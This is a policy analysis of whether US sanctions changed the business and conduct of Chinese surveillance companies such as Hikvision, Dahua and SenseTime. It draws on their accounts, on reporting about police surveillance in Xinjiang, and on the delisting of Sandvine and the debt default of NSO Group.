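Hikvision's reported revenue rose from about RMB 49.8 billion in 2018, the last full year before the procurement ban and the Entity List, to about RMB 81.4 billion in 2021. Its net profit rose from about RMB 11.4 billion to about RMB 16.8 billion. The company grew despite the export ban, the American investment ban and the Covered List, which were all introduced during those years.

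Growth then slowed. The table combines figures from Hikvision's 2024 accounts with its 2025 results, published in April (Hikvision, 2026). Amounts are in billions of yuan, and the average exchange rate in 2025 was 7.14 yuan to the dollar.

| Year | Total revenue | Net profit | Overseas revenue, main business | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 83.17 | 12.84 | 22.03 | 26.5% |
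| 2023 | 89.34 | 14.11 | 23.98 | 26.8% |
| 2024 | 92.50 | 11.98 | 25.99 | 28.1% |
| 2025 | 92.51 | 14.20 | 27.22 | 29.4% |

"Main business" leaves out eight newer businesses, which make products such as robots, home cameras, thermal imagers and car electronics. Including their foreign sales, overseas revenue was RMB 28.97 billion in 2023 and RMB 31.89 billion in 2024, or 34.5% of the total. The 2025 figure of RMB 27.22 billion covers only the main business, so it is an increase on the comparable 2024 figure, even though it is lower than the broader one.

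The broader measure is also the right one to compare with 2018, when Hikvision reported overseas revenue of about RMB 14.2 billion, or 28% of its total. By 2024 its foreign sales had grown by about 125% and its total revenue by 86%, so it had become more dependent on foreign customers while several foreign governments were trying to keep its products out.

The growth is harder to break down by country. Hikvision organises its foreign sales into four regions (Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Americas, and the Middle East and Africa), but its 2024 report divides revenue only into domestic and overseas. The company says that emerging markets delivered "sustained, robust growth" in 2025. Its 2024 report describes traffic systems in Southeast Asia, Central Asia and the Americas, and sales in more than 180 countries and regions. Overseas revenue rose in every year in the table, so gains elsewhere exceeded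 any losses in North America.

Growth in Hikvision's overseas revenue from its main business slowed from 8.8% in 2023 to 8.4% in 2024 and 4.7% in 2025. It was 5.8% in the first half of 2026, and Yicai's sponsored article *海康威视上半年净利润增近四成 全年营收有望破千亿* (2026) says turmoil in some regions held it back. Equipment bans may have contributed to the slowdown, but Hikvision also has fewer new markets to enter because it already sells almost everywhere.

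Sanctions may have raised the cost of foreign sales even where they did not reduce them. In 2024 Hikvision's gross profit rose by about RMB 0.9 billion, but its net profit fell by 15%, mainly because it spent more and also because it earned less from exchange-rate movements. Selling costs rose by 12%, more than three times as fast as revenue. The board told shareholders that the company faced "standing, severe repression in some foreign countries" and would keep investing more in overseas marketing. A firm that loses established customers has to pay to find and supply new ones. But selling costs also include sales staff in China and the newer businesses, so the accounts don't show how much of the increase came from sanctions.

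Profit has since recovered. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue rose by 12.6% to RMB 74.0 billion and net profit by 38.6% to RMB 12.9 billion, according to Hikvision's third-quarter report, *2026年三季度报告* (2026). Cash flow from operations fell by 47% over the same period, mainly because the company spent more on building up inventory. Much of the revenue growth came from the newer businesses, whose first-half sales rose by 29% to RMB 15.2 billion, more than Hikvision earned abroad from its main business.

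### Dahua's exit from the United States

Around the turn of 2024, Dahua gave up its American business, agreeing to sell its US subsidiary to a Taiwanese-owned company for $15 million. The price was about a third of one per cent of Dahua's annual revenue, which suggests that a business unable to get new models approved was no longer worth much.

After the sale, Dahua no longer competed directly for American customers, but its worldwide revenue rose from about RMB 23.7 billion in 2018 to about RMB 32.2 billion in 2024. Roughly half of its revenue now comes from outside China. Dahua depends more on foreign customers than Hikvision does, so it has more to lose if other countries adopt the American rules.

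The investment ban covered only Hikvision, so comparing its sales with Dahua's gives a rough check on how much the ban mattered. Yet Hikvision's revenue grew faster, by 86% between 2018 and 2024 compared with 36% for Dahua. Other differences between the companies, such as Hikvision's success with robots and thermal cameras, evidently affected sales more than the ban did.

### Who buys Chinese face recognition

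Company accounts give little information about who the foreign buyers are. The economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman collected records of international deals for face-recognition technology for their 2023 paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, and found 201 by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones.

The economists then compared buyers and found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import face recognition from China. To check whether this was simply because poorer countries buy from China when it is cheap, they looked at American exports of face recognition and Chinese exports of other advanced technologies, and found no similar pattern in either. Something about Chinese surveillance products in particular seems to attract these governments.

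Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese face recognition in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with a wider decline in their political institutions. The link to unrest is consistent with governments buying the technology to control protest. The technology may not have caused the decline, because a government becoming more repressive might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time.

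If the pattern still holds, the equipment bans have closed the wrong markets to limit repression. The United States, Canada, Britain and Australia have courts and a free press that can limit how police use cameras. The governments most likely to misuse the technology have mostly kept their markets open, and a company shut out of rich democracies has more reason to sell to them. The bans make more sense as protection against spying, which was their stated purpose.

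The economists counted deals, so a trial at one airport could weigh as much as a system for a whole city. Most of the deals also predate the FCC's equipment ban, which closed much of the American market, so the study can't show whether Chinese companies sold more to autocracies afterwards.

*AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the same four economists, found that local unrest in China led authorities to buy more face-recognition technology, and that their suppliers went on to produce more new software and became more likely to export. One likely reason is that government contracts give companies access to large amounts of video they can use to improve their products. Losing American customers doesn't cut off this access, but a fall in Chinese government orders could.

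### SenseTime's move into generative AI

SenseTime's sales to Chinese cities fell sharply soon after it went public. Revenue from its Smart City division, which sold software for managing traffic and public spaces, fell from about RMB 2.1 billion in 2021, or 46% of the company's total, to about RMB 1.1 billion in 2022. Total revenue fell from about RMB 4.7 billion in 2021 to RMB 3.4 billion in 2023.

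Generative AI then replaced the lost business. In 2025 it brought in RMB 3.6 billion, or 72.4% of SenseTime's revenue, up from 63.7% a year earlier, as Lin reports in *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth*. Total revenue rose by 33% to RMB 5 billion, passing its 2021 level. Revenue from computer vision, which includes the remaining surveillance business and software for companies and other customers, grew by only 3.4%, to RMB 1.1 billion.

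SenseTime's net loss shrank from RMB 4.3 billion in 2024 to RMB 1.8 billion in 2025, partly because it cut costs and collected debts better. But Lin notes that other gains more than tripled to RMB 1.9 billion, including RMB 938 million in the first half from disposing of subsidiaries. SenseTime's operations also used more cash than they generated, and it relied on RMB 5.6 billion of new financing, mostly from issuing shares and from investments in its subsidiaries or other capital injections. Evidently, it could still raise capital from other sources despite the American investment ban.

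In the first half of 2026 SenseTime made its first net profit since going public, and its overseas revenue rose by 127%. Its surveillance products had made it politically toxic in the United States, but it was finding foreign customers for other products. The growth is less impressive if overseas revenue was small to begin with, and the profit may not last, particularly since one-off gains had helped so much the year before.

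The move into generative AI changed what SenseTime sells more than any sanction had. The timing suggests that U.S. sanctions did not push the company out of surveillance. Its Smart City division lost about half its revenue in 2022, more than two years after the United States put SenseTime on the Entity List. Chinese cities were then under lockdowns and short of money, and they did not need American approval to order SenseTime's software. Some may also have switched to other suppliers. Generative AI became a commercial opportunity only after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year.

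### Sanctions and the other causes

Hikvision's accounts allow a simple test of whether sanctions were the main cause of its slower growth. Equipment bans apply only abroad, so if they had caused most of the slowdown, foreign sales should have fared worse than sales in China.

Between 2022 and 2025, Hikvision's overseas revenue from its main business rose by 24%. Its domestic revenue from the same products, calculated by subtracting overseas sales and revenue from its newer businesses from the total, fell by 14%, from RMB 46.1 billion to RMB 39.8 billion. The export ban on American parts could have hurt sales in both markets, but it doesn't easily explain why overseas sales grew while domestic sales fell.

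Chinese public spending is a better explanation. Sales by the Hikvision division that serves public bodies fell 17%, from RMB 16.1 billion in 2022 to RMB 13.5 billion in 2024, which fits the fall in local governments' income from land sales. The division's customers include traffic authorities, water managers and environmental agencies as well as police, so its sales can't be used to measure police surveillance.

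The property slump also reduced private demand, because fewer new offices and housing estates needed cameras, gates and entry systems. The first risk Hikvision lists for shareholders in its 2024 report is the continuing adjustment of fiscal spending and property investment in China. The report also discusses geopolitical risks and countries that use supply chains to compete, even though a Chinese company might prefer not to dwell on American sanctions in an official report.

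Competition probably lowered prices as well. In 2024 Hikvision sold 7.9% more units than in 2023 but earned only 3.5% more revenue, so its average revenue per unit fell by about 4%. Some of that may reflect a different mix of products, since the company's range runs from storage devices to industrial robots. Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a gradual shift that year from pursuing revenue growth to improving the quality of its operations. Yicai adds that the company withdrew from ruinous competition at home, so part of the fall in domestic revenue in 2025 was its own choice. In the first half of 2026 domestic sales grew again, by 5%, and the gross margin reached almost 50%.

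The comparison between sales at home and abroad has weaknesses. Hikvision's foreign sales might have grown much faster without the bans, especially in North America and Europe, where customers can afford expensive systems. The slump at home also gave the company a reason to try harder abroad, so the two markets aren't independent. And Chinese buyers may have favoured blacklisted companies out of loyalty or because officials told them to buy domestic products, which would hide some of the damage from the blacklisting.

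Even allowing for this, the sanctions look like a secondary cause of the firms' commercial troubles. They ended most of the firms' federal business in the United States and have steadily narrowed what the firms can sell to other customers there. But Chinese budgets and property developers did more to reduce sales of surveillance equipment in China, the firms' most important market.

SenseTime's recovery has made it more vulnerable to the restrictions on supply, because generative models need much more computing power than face recognition. Its gross margin fell from 42.9% to 41% in 2025, which Lin attributes to the cost of generative AI infrastructure. A shortage of advanced chips would now threaten nearly three-quarters of its revenue.

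## Police surveillance and abuse after the blacklisting

Police in Xinjiang had built most of their surveillance system before the United States blacklisted anyone for supplying it. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) traces the system to July 2009, when hundreds of people died in riots there. Officials concluded that the police had missed the warning signs, and set out to combine police files with records from banks, railways and phone companies. The article is part of an Associated Press investigation that drew on leaked emails, confidential documents, procurement records and more than 100 interviews.

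### How police used the technology in Xinjiang

The central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, ran on software from Landasoft, a Shanghai company. Landasoft signed contracts with Xinjiang police in autumn 2015. Workers then installed millions of cameras and connected more than 7,000 police outposts, while nearly 100,000 new officers went door to door collecting names, addresses, fingerprints and face scans.

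The software compiled a file on each person and added tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators questioned people, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. People often started with 100 points and lost points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. In one week of 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and police detained most of them. The whole campaign put around a million people in camps and prisons.

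Face recognition helped enforce the results at checkpoints. In summer 2019 Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, scanned her identity card at a shopping mall and looked into the camera. An alarm went off and guards pulled her aside, according to ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020). Outside her own police precinct, she usually pretended to have forgotten her card and passed as a member of China's Han majority.

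Her trick suggests that the checkpoint relied heavily on the card. The camera only had to confirm that her face matched it (one-to-one verification), and the alarm presumably came from what the police database held about her. This kind of repression doesn't need the most accurate algorithm. A former officer told Kang that cameras often misidentified people, and Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a bug after the software wrongly classed hundreds of people as high-risk. Superiors still told officers that "computers cannot lie", and officials set arrest quotas. Worse technology might have led police to detain different innocent people, so even a sanction that damaged the software would not necessarily have reduced detentions.

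Several of the blacklisted companies were directly involved in this system. Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) describes an IPVM analysis of the Xinjiang Police Files, a leaked collection of police documents, which found that Hikvision cameras were deeply integrated into a programme for tracking and detaining Uyghurs. Ovalbek Turdakun, a Christian from the Kyrgyz minority who spent ten months in detention, said that guards watched his cell through Hikvision cameras and ordered detainees over loudspeakers to stay seated and silent. According to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023), Hikvision disputes any involvement in abuses.

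SenseTime's former joint venture, SenseNets, left a database open on the internet with location data on more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang. The database labelled them by ethnicity, and 28% were Uyghur. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and doesn't target any ethnic group.

### What the authorities bought after 2019

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), from the Washington research group C4ADS, has the largest collection of later purchasing records. It covers procurement in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and shows that police were still buying biometric technology that uses AI. Hikvision and Uniview, another blacklisted camera maker, remained major manufacturers of the equipment. Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecoms companies, supplied most of the projects.

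C4ADS studied 346,298 records, including 112,077 from Xinjiang dated September 2020 to April 2025 (Tatlow and Feng, 2026, *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*). It searched them for 165 Chinese terms associated with digital surveillance and flagged contracts containing at least two, because a single term such as "big data" might appear in an order for school computers. The search found 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which named a police bureau as the buyer (Introvigne, 2026, *The Paper Trail of Repression*).

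The leading supplier, Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, had only 14 of these contracts. China Mobile's Xinjiang branch had ten and CCS Public Information Industry had seven, so the top three together won about 8%. A market this fragmented is hard to control through the sellers, because if one distributor loses its supply or becomes too wary to sell, many competitors could take its place. The fragmentation also helps explain how Hikvision could remain important without signing the contracts itself, since a local company can win the police tender and buy the cameras from Hikvision or a wholesaler.

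These records can't show whether surveillance purchases rose or fell after the blacklisting, because those from Xinjiang start almost a year later. ChinaFile's earlier study, *State of Surveillance* (2020), analysed about 76,000 procurement notices from across China between 2004 and May 2020, but the two teams selected their documents differently, so their counts aren't comparable. C4ADS also warns that the authorities may not publish the most sensitive contracts. If officials became more secretive after 2019, purchases would seem to fall even if police were buying as much as before.

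Another C4ADS report covers the data centres that store and process the information. A 2024 contract for the Yanqi Vocational Technical School specified face-recognition hardware and American processors and graphics cards for a system that tracks students' movements, meals and curfews (C4ADS (2026)). The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that also runs farms, companies and cities and is under American sanctions.

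The specified chips were below the performance level at which American item controls on AI chips begin, so only an end-user control could have stopped the sale. The specification shows that a buyer in Xinjiang still expected to be able to get American parts five years after the first listings, though it doesn't prove that any were delivered.

### Ten abandoned contracts

The clearest change in a listed company's conduct came in December 2024, when Hikvision announced that it had ended contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang. It had held the contracts through five subsidiaries that the United States added to the Entity List in 2023 (Reuters, 2024). When it listed them, the Commerce Department confirmed that protecting human rights worldwide was a ground for adding companies (Wang, *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist*).

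Later that month Dahua said it and its subsidiaries would also leave five projects in the region. Some had already ended early and others were still running, according to Reuters' *China's Dahua Technology to exit projects in Xinjiang*. Dahua gave no reason.

American pressure plausibly led Hikvision to give up its Xinjiang contracts. The company kept them for more than five years after the US blacklisted it, then gave them up within two years of the US blacklisting the subsidiaries that held them. Donald Trump was also about to return to office and had chosen Marco Rubio, a critic of Hikvision, as secretary of state. Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang* presents the exit as an attempt to avoid further sanctions.

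But there were also commercial reasons to leave. The contracts dated from 2017 and had entered a long maintenance phase, so the company had probably done the most profitable work. The Financial Times estimated the contracts' combined value at "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which is small for a company with annual revenue of about $13 billion. Many Chinese local governments were short of money, and Dahua's announcement mentioned resolving debts. Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts* links Dahua's exit to changing market conditions.

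Neither announcement shows that police lost the use of any cameras. A supplier can end a maintenance contract and leave the equipment in place for another company to service. Dahua said it would dispose of the projects' assets, which could mean selling them to the local government. To find out whether the exits reduced surveillance, researchers would need to know who took over the systems and how many cameras were still working a year later. Four of Hikvision's subsidiaries were named after the counties of Luopu, Moyu, Pishan and Yutian, so researchers could in principle compare these counties with neighbouring ones that used other suppliers, but foreign researchers can't currently collect the information needed.

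### Ethnicity recognition after the denials

Before the sanctions, Chinese authorities openly asked for software that could pick out Uyghurs, and not only in Xinjiang. Healy's (2021) evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, cites a project in Gansu province that required software to label faces automatically by age, gender and ethnicity, with "Han and Uyghur" as the ethnic categories. He found that such requirements were common in government surveillance tenders elsewhere in China.

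Several companies later denied offering the feature or said they had removed it. Hikvision told the Danish newspaper Politiken that its software had not focused on any single ethnic group, but IPVM found that the company's own website listed a camera with a function for telling Uyghurs from Han. Hikvision had also sold a broader function that classified people only as minority or non-minority. A company could truthfully say it had withdrawn one of these functions while still selling the other.

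Customers still sought tools to monitor minorities after the denials. The China Project reports that in December 2022 Hikvision won a contract in Hainan, an island province at the other end of China from Xinjiang, that specified Uyghur detection. The following year it won a project at Minjiang University in Fujian that required alerts about minority students fasting during Ramadan (IPVM's *Hikvision Wins Project Requiring Ramadan Alerts Against Minorities* (2023)). Hikvision's *Partner Letter* (2023), sent to its dealers the day after IPVM asked about the project, says that the company "does not offer ethnic minority recognition".

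Both could be true. Chinese officials often copy specifications from one tender to another, and a supplier might sign a contract without delivering every function in it. But a company that had really given up this business would have good reason to turn down a customer who asked for it in writing. Louisa Greve of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, a Washington advocacy group, made this objection about Minjiang.

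C4ADS took the search terms for its 2026 study from the language of the security system, and they included "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". This shows that officials still referred to the function in purchasing, but not how many recent contracts required it or which companies supplied it. Testing whether the firms' current software can identify ethnicity would mean running it on photographs of people from different groups. No independent laboratory has published such a test, and NIST's accuracy tests don't measure this ability.

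The companies' other work in Xinjiang is easier to document. IPVM found more than a dozen Hikvision advertisements for jobs inside a base of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Some barred Uyghurs from applying. Other advertisements showed that Hikvision was still working on large surveillance projects in the region, even as it told critics that it respected human rights. Hikvision denied training AI at the base and deleted the advertisements shortly after IPVM contacted it.

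### American technology in Chinese policing

The 2025 Associated Press (AP) investigation found that American companies played a larger part in building these systems than the focus on Chinese camera makers suggests. In 2009, IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield, the national police data system. Landasoft began as a seller of i2, an IBM program for analysing connections between people, and later copied it, according to leaked emails. Engineers told the AP that Xinjiang police favoured Chinese hardware but found foreign software irreplaceable because it performed better and worked with their existing American-built databases.

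Most of these sales came before the sanctions. Kang reports that the flow of American technology slowed considerably starting in 2019 because of both outrage and sanctions. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until the sanctions stopped them. IBM suspended business with Huadi in 2019.

But some sales continued. Dell and its subsidiary VMware sold cloud software and storage to police and related bodies in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022. That year the disk maker Seagate advertised drives "tailor made" for Chinese police video systems, and it was still promoting products to police at trade events in 2025. Prisons run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps also bought Seagate or Western Digital drives, according to Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens*. Hard disks have only three large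 makers worldwide, which makes them the nearest thing to a choke point in the surveillance supply chain, yet American disks still reached prisons in the region the sanctions were about.

IBM called any past dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and said it had banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. It said it had no record of anyone selling i2 to Xinjiang's police, although leaked emails and marketing posts show Chinese agents doing so. IBM's statement could still be accurate if the agents did not report their customers to the company. Nvidia said it doesn't make surveillance systems or work with police in China. Microsoft found no evidence that it had knowingly sold technology to the military or police for updates to the Golden Shield. Intel, Dell, Cisco, Thermo Fisher and Amazon's cloud business said they follow export-control policies, while Seagate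 and Western Digital said they obey all relevant laws. Oracle and Hewlett Packard Enterprise would not comment on the record.

Many of the sales may well have been legal. Congress restricted exports of police equipment to China after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, but the restriction doesn't account for newer technologies or general products such as databases and servers. Raj Bhala, a trade-law specialist at the University of Kansas, said the cases raised concerns about "possible" violations and that he would need more facts. After the investigation appeared, Senator Josh Hawley said he wanted to call the companies before Congress (Associated Press' *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role* (2025)).

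Police still use the older American equipment, and contracts to maintain IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products remain common, often through third parties. One system monitors the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who have spent 16 years protesting against the seizure of their land. Officers have repeatedly stopped them on their way to petition the government in Beijing. An export ban on new goods cannot disable a server that police bought a decade ago, although refusing software updates and spare parts could gradually make it less reliable.

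### Unrest, police orders and innovation

Sanctions on suppliers also don't reduce the police's demand for surveillance. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured what drives that demand. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and face-recognition companies.

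Their first question was whether local governments buy more face recognition after unrest. They divided the country into prefectures, administrative areas that usually include a city and its surroundings, and estimated an equation of this form:

police AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect controls for places that always buy a lot, and the quarter effect for changes across the whole country. Unrest and purchases are measured in standard deviations, which show how much each normally varies. β was about 0.20, so a rise of one standard deviation in unrest led to a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in purchases. That is roughly 18 more incidents and 0.7 more contracts, compared with quarterly averages of 2.4 incidents and 1.7 contracts per prefecture. Purchases rose mainly in the quarter after the unrest and hardly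 at all before it.

A growing city might have both more protests and more police contracts for unrelated reasons. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used only the variation in unrest that came from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it is unlikely to affect police purchases three months later in any other way. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

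Their next question was whether the technology works. Weather that favours protest led to less unrest where police had already bought more face recognition:

unrest = 0.918 × favourable weather − 0.227 × (favourable weather × earlier police AI purchases) + other terms

Where purchases were one standard deviation above average, the effect of the weather fell by about a quarter, from 0.918 to 0.691. This result is only weakly significant in this version of the analysis but more significant with some other controls. Where police had also bought many cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the drop came from police use and not simply from a local government's interest in technology.

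The contracts also helped the suppliers. Within two years of its first police contract from an area with above-average unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new software was for commercial customers, so police spending on repression in effect subsidised commercial products.

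The study provides less evidence about Xinjiang itself, because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which issued almost 40% of the police AI contracts there. Its contract data also end in 2019, so it can't show whether sanctions weakened the link between unrest and purchases. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

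### Why pressure on suppliers rarely reaches the police

The police had many other suppliers. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies, 1,095 of which had won at least one public security contract. The American listings of 2019 and 2020 named about 15 technology companies. Those included the market leaders, so comparing the totals overstates how easily police could replace them. But police don't need a market leader's technology to compare a face with an identity card at a checkpoint.

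A blacklisted company also loses less by displeasing Washington than by displeasing the Chinese authorities, its biggest customer. They own part of Hikvision, regulate the companies and can pay more if sanctions raise costs. Unlike Apple or Volkswagen, a police bureau in Kashgar has no reason to drop a supplier to protect its own reputation.

The United States also acted against the users, listing Xinjiang's police bodies and, as Hogan Lovells noted, announcing visa restrictions on officials responsible for the detentions. But a police bureau that buys from a Chinese distributor seldom deals with a foreign exporter, so listing it does little to cut off its supplies. Kondi therefore recommends measures against distributors as well as manufacturers, and C4ADS wants exporters to check what happened to dual-use goods after delivery to regions with a record of atrocities.

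Suppliers from other democracies can also fill gaps. Tatlow and Feng report that a subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million from Hong Kong's police in 2021 and 2023 for fingerprint and palm-print systems, after Beijing imposed its national security law on the city. Hong Kong's police switched on face recognition across their street-camera network on 16 November 2026. They told the state-run Global Times that officers would review every match and that the system also protected national security (Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

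### Language models

Censors and police can now also use language models to read text on a scale that would once have required thousands of people. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a model that flags sensitive posts. Older filters look for banned words, whereas a language model can recognise a complaint about corrupt police even if the writer uses a joke or an old proverb.

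OpenAI has found similar uses among its own customers. In February 2025 it said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on code for a tool to monitor anti-China protests in Western countries and report on them to Chinese authorities. The tool seemed to run on a version of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that another banned user had asked for help with a proposal for a system to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of Uyghurs' movements. The proposal doesn't show that anyone built the system, but the idea closely resembles what Xinjiang's platform was doing in 2017.

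Camera makers are adopting the technology too. Hikvision, for example, lists its own "Guanlan" large AI models among its products. The 2019 listings concentrated on companies that identify people from images. Face recognition remains important, as Hong Kong shows, but a police force can now add a language model from a supplier that has never sold a camera. These examples don't show how often police use such models or how many people the models have harmed.

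### Detention policy and the limits of access

In December 2019, two months after the first listings, Chinese officials announced that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Associated Press reporters who toured Xinjiang in 2021 found that the armoured vehicles, most of the razor wire and many of the street cameras had gone. The timing alone does not show that the sanctions caused these changes.

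There are several other explanations. The authorities had already sent many detainees to ordinary prisons, which could hold them for much longer without the need to run camps. They may also have decided that mass detention had achieved its purpose, or that it was too expensive and too damaging to China's reputation. Leaked documents, satellite photographs and former detainees' accounts had drawn attention to the camps before October 2019. The export ban affected technology companies, and it is hard to see how a shortage of American processors would have led officials to release prisoners.

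Police can maintain control with fewer visible cameras and checkpoints. Once they have a file on nearly everyone, they can restrict travel without stopping people in the street. Kang reports that vast numbers of people in Xinjiang and Tibet still cannot travel freely. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of severe repression amounting to crimes against humanity.

Outsiders can't measure how much has changed. The United Nations human rights office said in 2022 that it could not confirm the closure of the camps. Reporters usually travel under observation, residents risk punishment for speaking to them, and relatives abroad often have no contact with their families. Researchers would need regular figures on detentions, prison sentences and travel bans from before and after 2019 to distinguish a real decline in abuse from a change of method. Without those figures, they could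 miss any small benefit from the sanctions.

### The case that sanctions helped

Supporters can argue that a government should not let its companies equip an abusive police force, even if the police will find another supplier. Ziba Murat, a Uyghur American who had not heard from her mother in Xinjiang since 2018, told The Wire China in 2020 that the listings were "overdue" and that American companies should not be complicit in any way. By this standard, the fact that the cameras kept running is not a decisive objection to the listings.

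The standard still requires American goods to stop reaching the police, and progress on that is mixed. The largest partnerships ended, and American companies that still sell to Chinese police now risk a public scandal as well as a fine. But sales continued in 2022 and American chips were specified in 2024, so the United States has not ended its companies' involvement.

Sanctions may also have made other companies more careful. Nvidia promoted its work with two Chinese surveillance firms in 2022 but has since told the Associated Press that those relationships have ended. Publicity could sometimes have the same effect without a listing. SenseTime sold its stake in SenseNets in 2018, before it was blacklisted, and IBM banned sales to Xinjiang's police in 2015. However, Fidelity still held a stake in SenseTime in 2020 and said it had received assurances about the company's compliance. The listings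 probably added to existing pressure and mattered most for American suppliers, who faced legal penalties.

Public condemnation can matter to victims too. Nicole Morgret of the Uyghur Human Rights Project called the listings the most concrete response to the crisis until then. The listings put the American government's authority behind testimony that Beijing was denying, and gave campaigners in other countries an official finding to cite.

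The message was weaker because it came during a trade war. Matt Sheehan told Hawkins that people in China saw the listings as an attempt to undercut leading companies "with a gesture to human rights". Later decisions gave that view some support. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for concessions on minerals and trade, and the Pentagon did not cite Xinjiang in its reasons for listing Hikvision in 2026.

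Uyghurs disagreed about the value of the measures. Otkur Arslan, an activist in the Netherlands, called the sanctions on companies such as SenseTime "symbolic at best" because other firms supplied the same technology. He said he had seen no improvement in Xinjiang.

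## Cases where a sanctioned firm could earn its way off the list

The Chinese firms blacklisted in 2019 sold mainly to a government that wanted the surveillance, and Washington has never published what they would have to do to be removed. A blacklist might change a firm's conduct more if the firm needs Western customers and knows what would end the sanction. Four firms provide some evidence on this. Sandvine makes equipment for inspecting internet traffic, NSO Group makes spyware that breaks into phones, and NtechLab of Russia and Megvii of China sell face recognition.

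### Sandvine's eight months on the Entity List

Sandvine, a Canadian company, sells deep-packet inspection technology. Ordinary network equipment reads the address on each packet of data and passes it on, while deep-packet inspection also examines what the packet contains or which application sent it. Phone companies use it to stop video from slowing down other traffic. Governments can use it to block news sites, see who visits them, or redirect a target's phone to a page that installs spyware.

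The US Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List on 27 February 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It accused the company of supplying Egypt's government with equipment that enabled "mass web-monitoring and censorship", and the listing effectively cut Sandvine off from American technology, according to BNN Bloomberg. Bad publicity had achieved less, as Sandvine stopped working with Belarus in 2020 after reports that the authorities had used its equipment to block websites during protests, but stayed in Egypt.

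After the listing, Sandvine replaced its leadership and decided to sell only to democracies. Control passed from Francisco Partners, an American private-equity firm, to Sandvine's lenders. By October the company had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving another 24, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). It had also brought human-rights experts into management, set up a committee to vet business decisions, and promised to spend profits on protecting rights.

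Commerce removed Sandvine from the Entity List on 21 October 2024, less than eight months after listing it. Sandvine (2024) attributed the removal to a "democracy-only" realignment of its business. The company has since renamed itself AppLogic Networks.

This is the best evidence in the record that a listing can change what a surveillance company does. The change was large and quick, and the company lost customers as a result. But the figures come from a company that wanted to be removed and an agency that wanted to show that its sanctions worked, and the announcement doesn't name any of the 56 countries. Nearly half of the exits were unfinished when Commerce removed the company from the list. The digital-rights group Access Now welcomed the reforms in its statement *Proceed with caution* (2024) but warned against making the case a precedent for premature removals.

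Commerce did keep some leverage over Sandvine. It said that it and the State Department would monitor whether the company honored its promises, and relisting the company would take only a majority vote, while removing it required a unanimous one.

Sandvine's departure ended its own part in the abuse, but people in those countries may not face less censorship, because some of its former customers may have continued with another company's equipment. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that Pakistan first built its national web-monitoring system with Sandvine's technology, then replaced that technology in 2023 with equipment from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. This happened before the listing, but it shows that a government can find another supplier of deep-packet inspection.

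### NSO Group's damaged finances

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Some versions use "zero-click" attacks, which infect a phone without its owner opening a file or following a link.

Commerce listed NSO in November 2021 for supplying spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. The listing restricted NSO's access to American goods and technology but did not freeze its assets or generally forbid dealings with it, as the sanctions tracker SpyLedger (2026) notes.

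NSO defaulted on $500 million of debt after the listing, and creditors foreclosed on its parent company in 2023, according to The Record. The listing was only one cause. NSO had borrowed the money earlier to buy out Francisco Partners, a former owner. Newspapers had exposed widespread misuse of Pegasus in July 2021, and in the month of the listing Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy such tools from 102 to 37.

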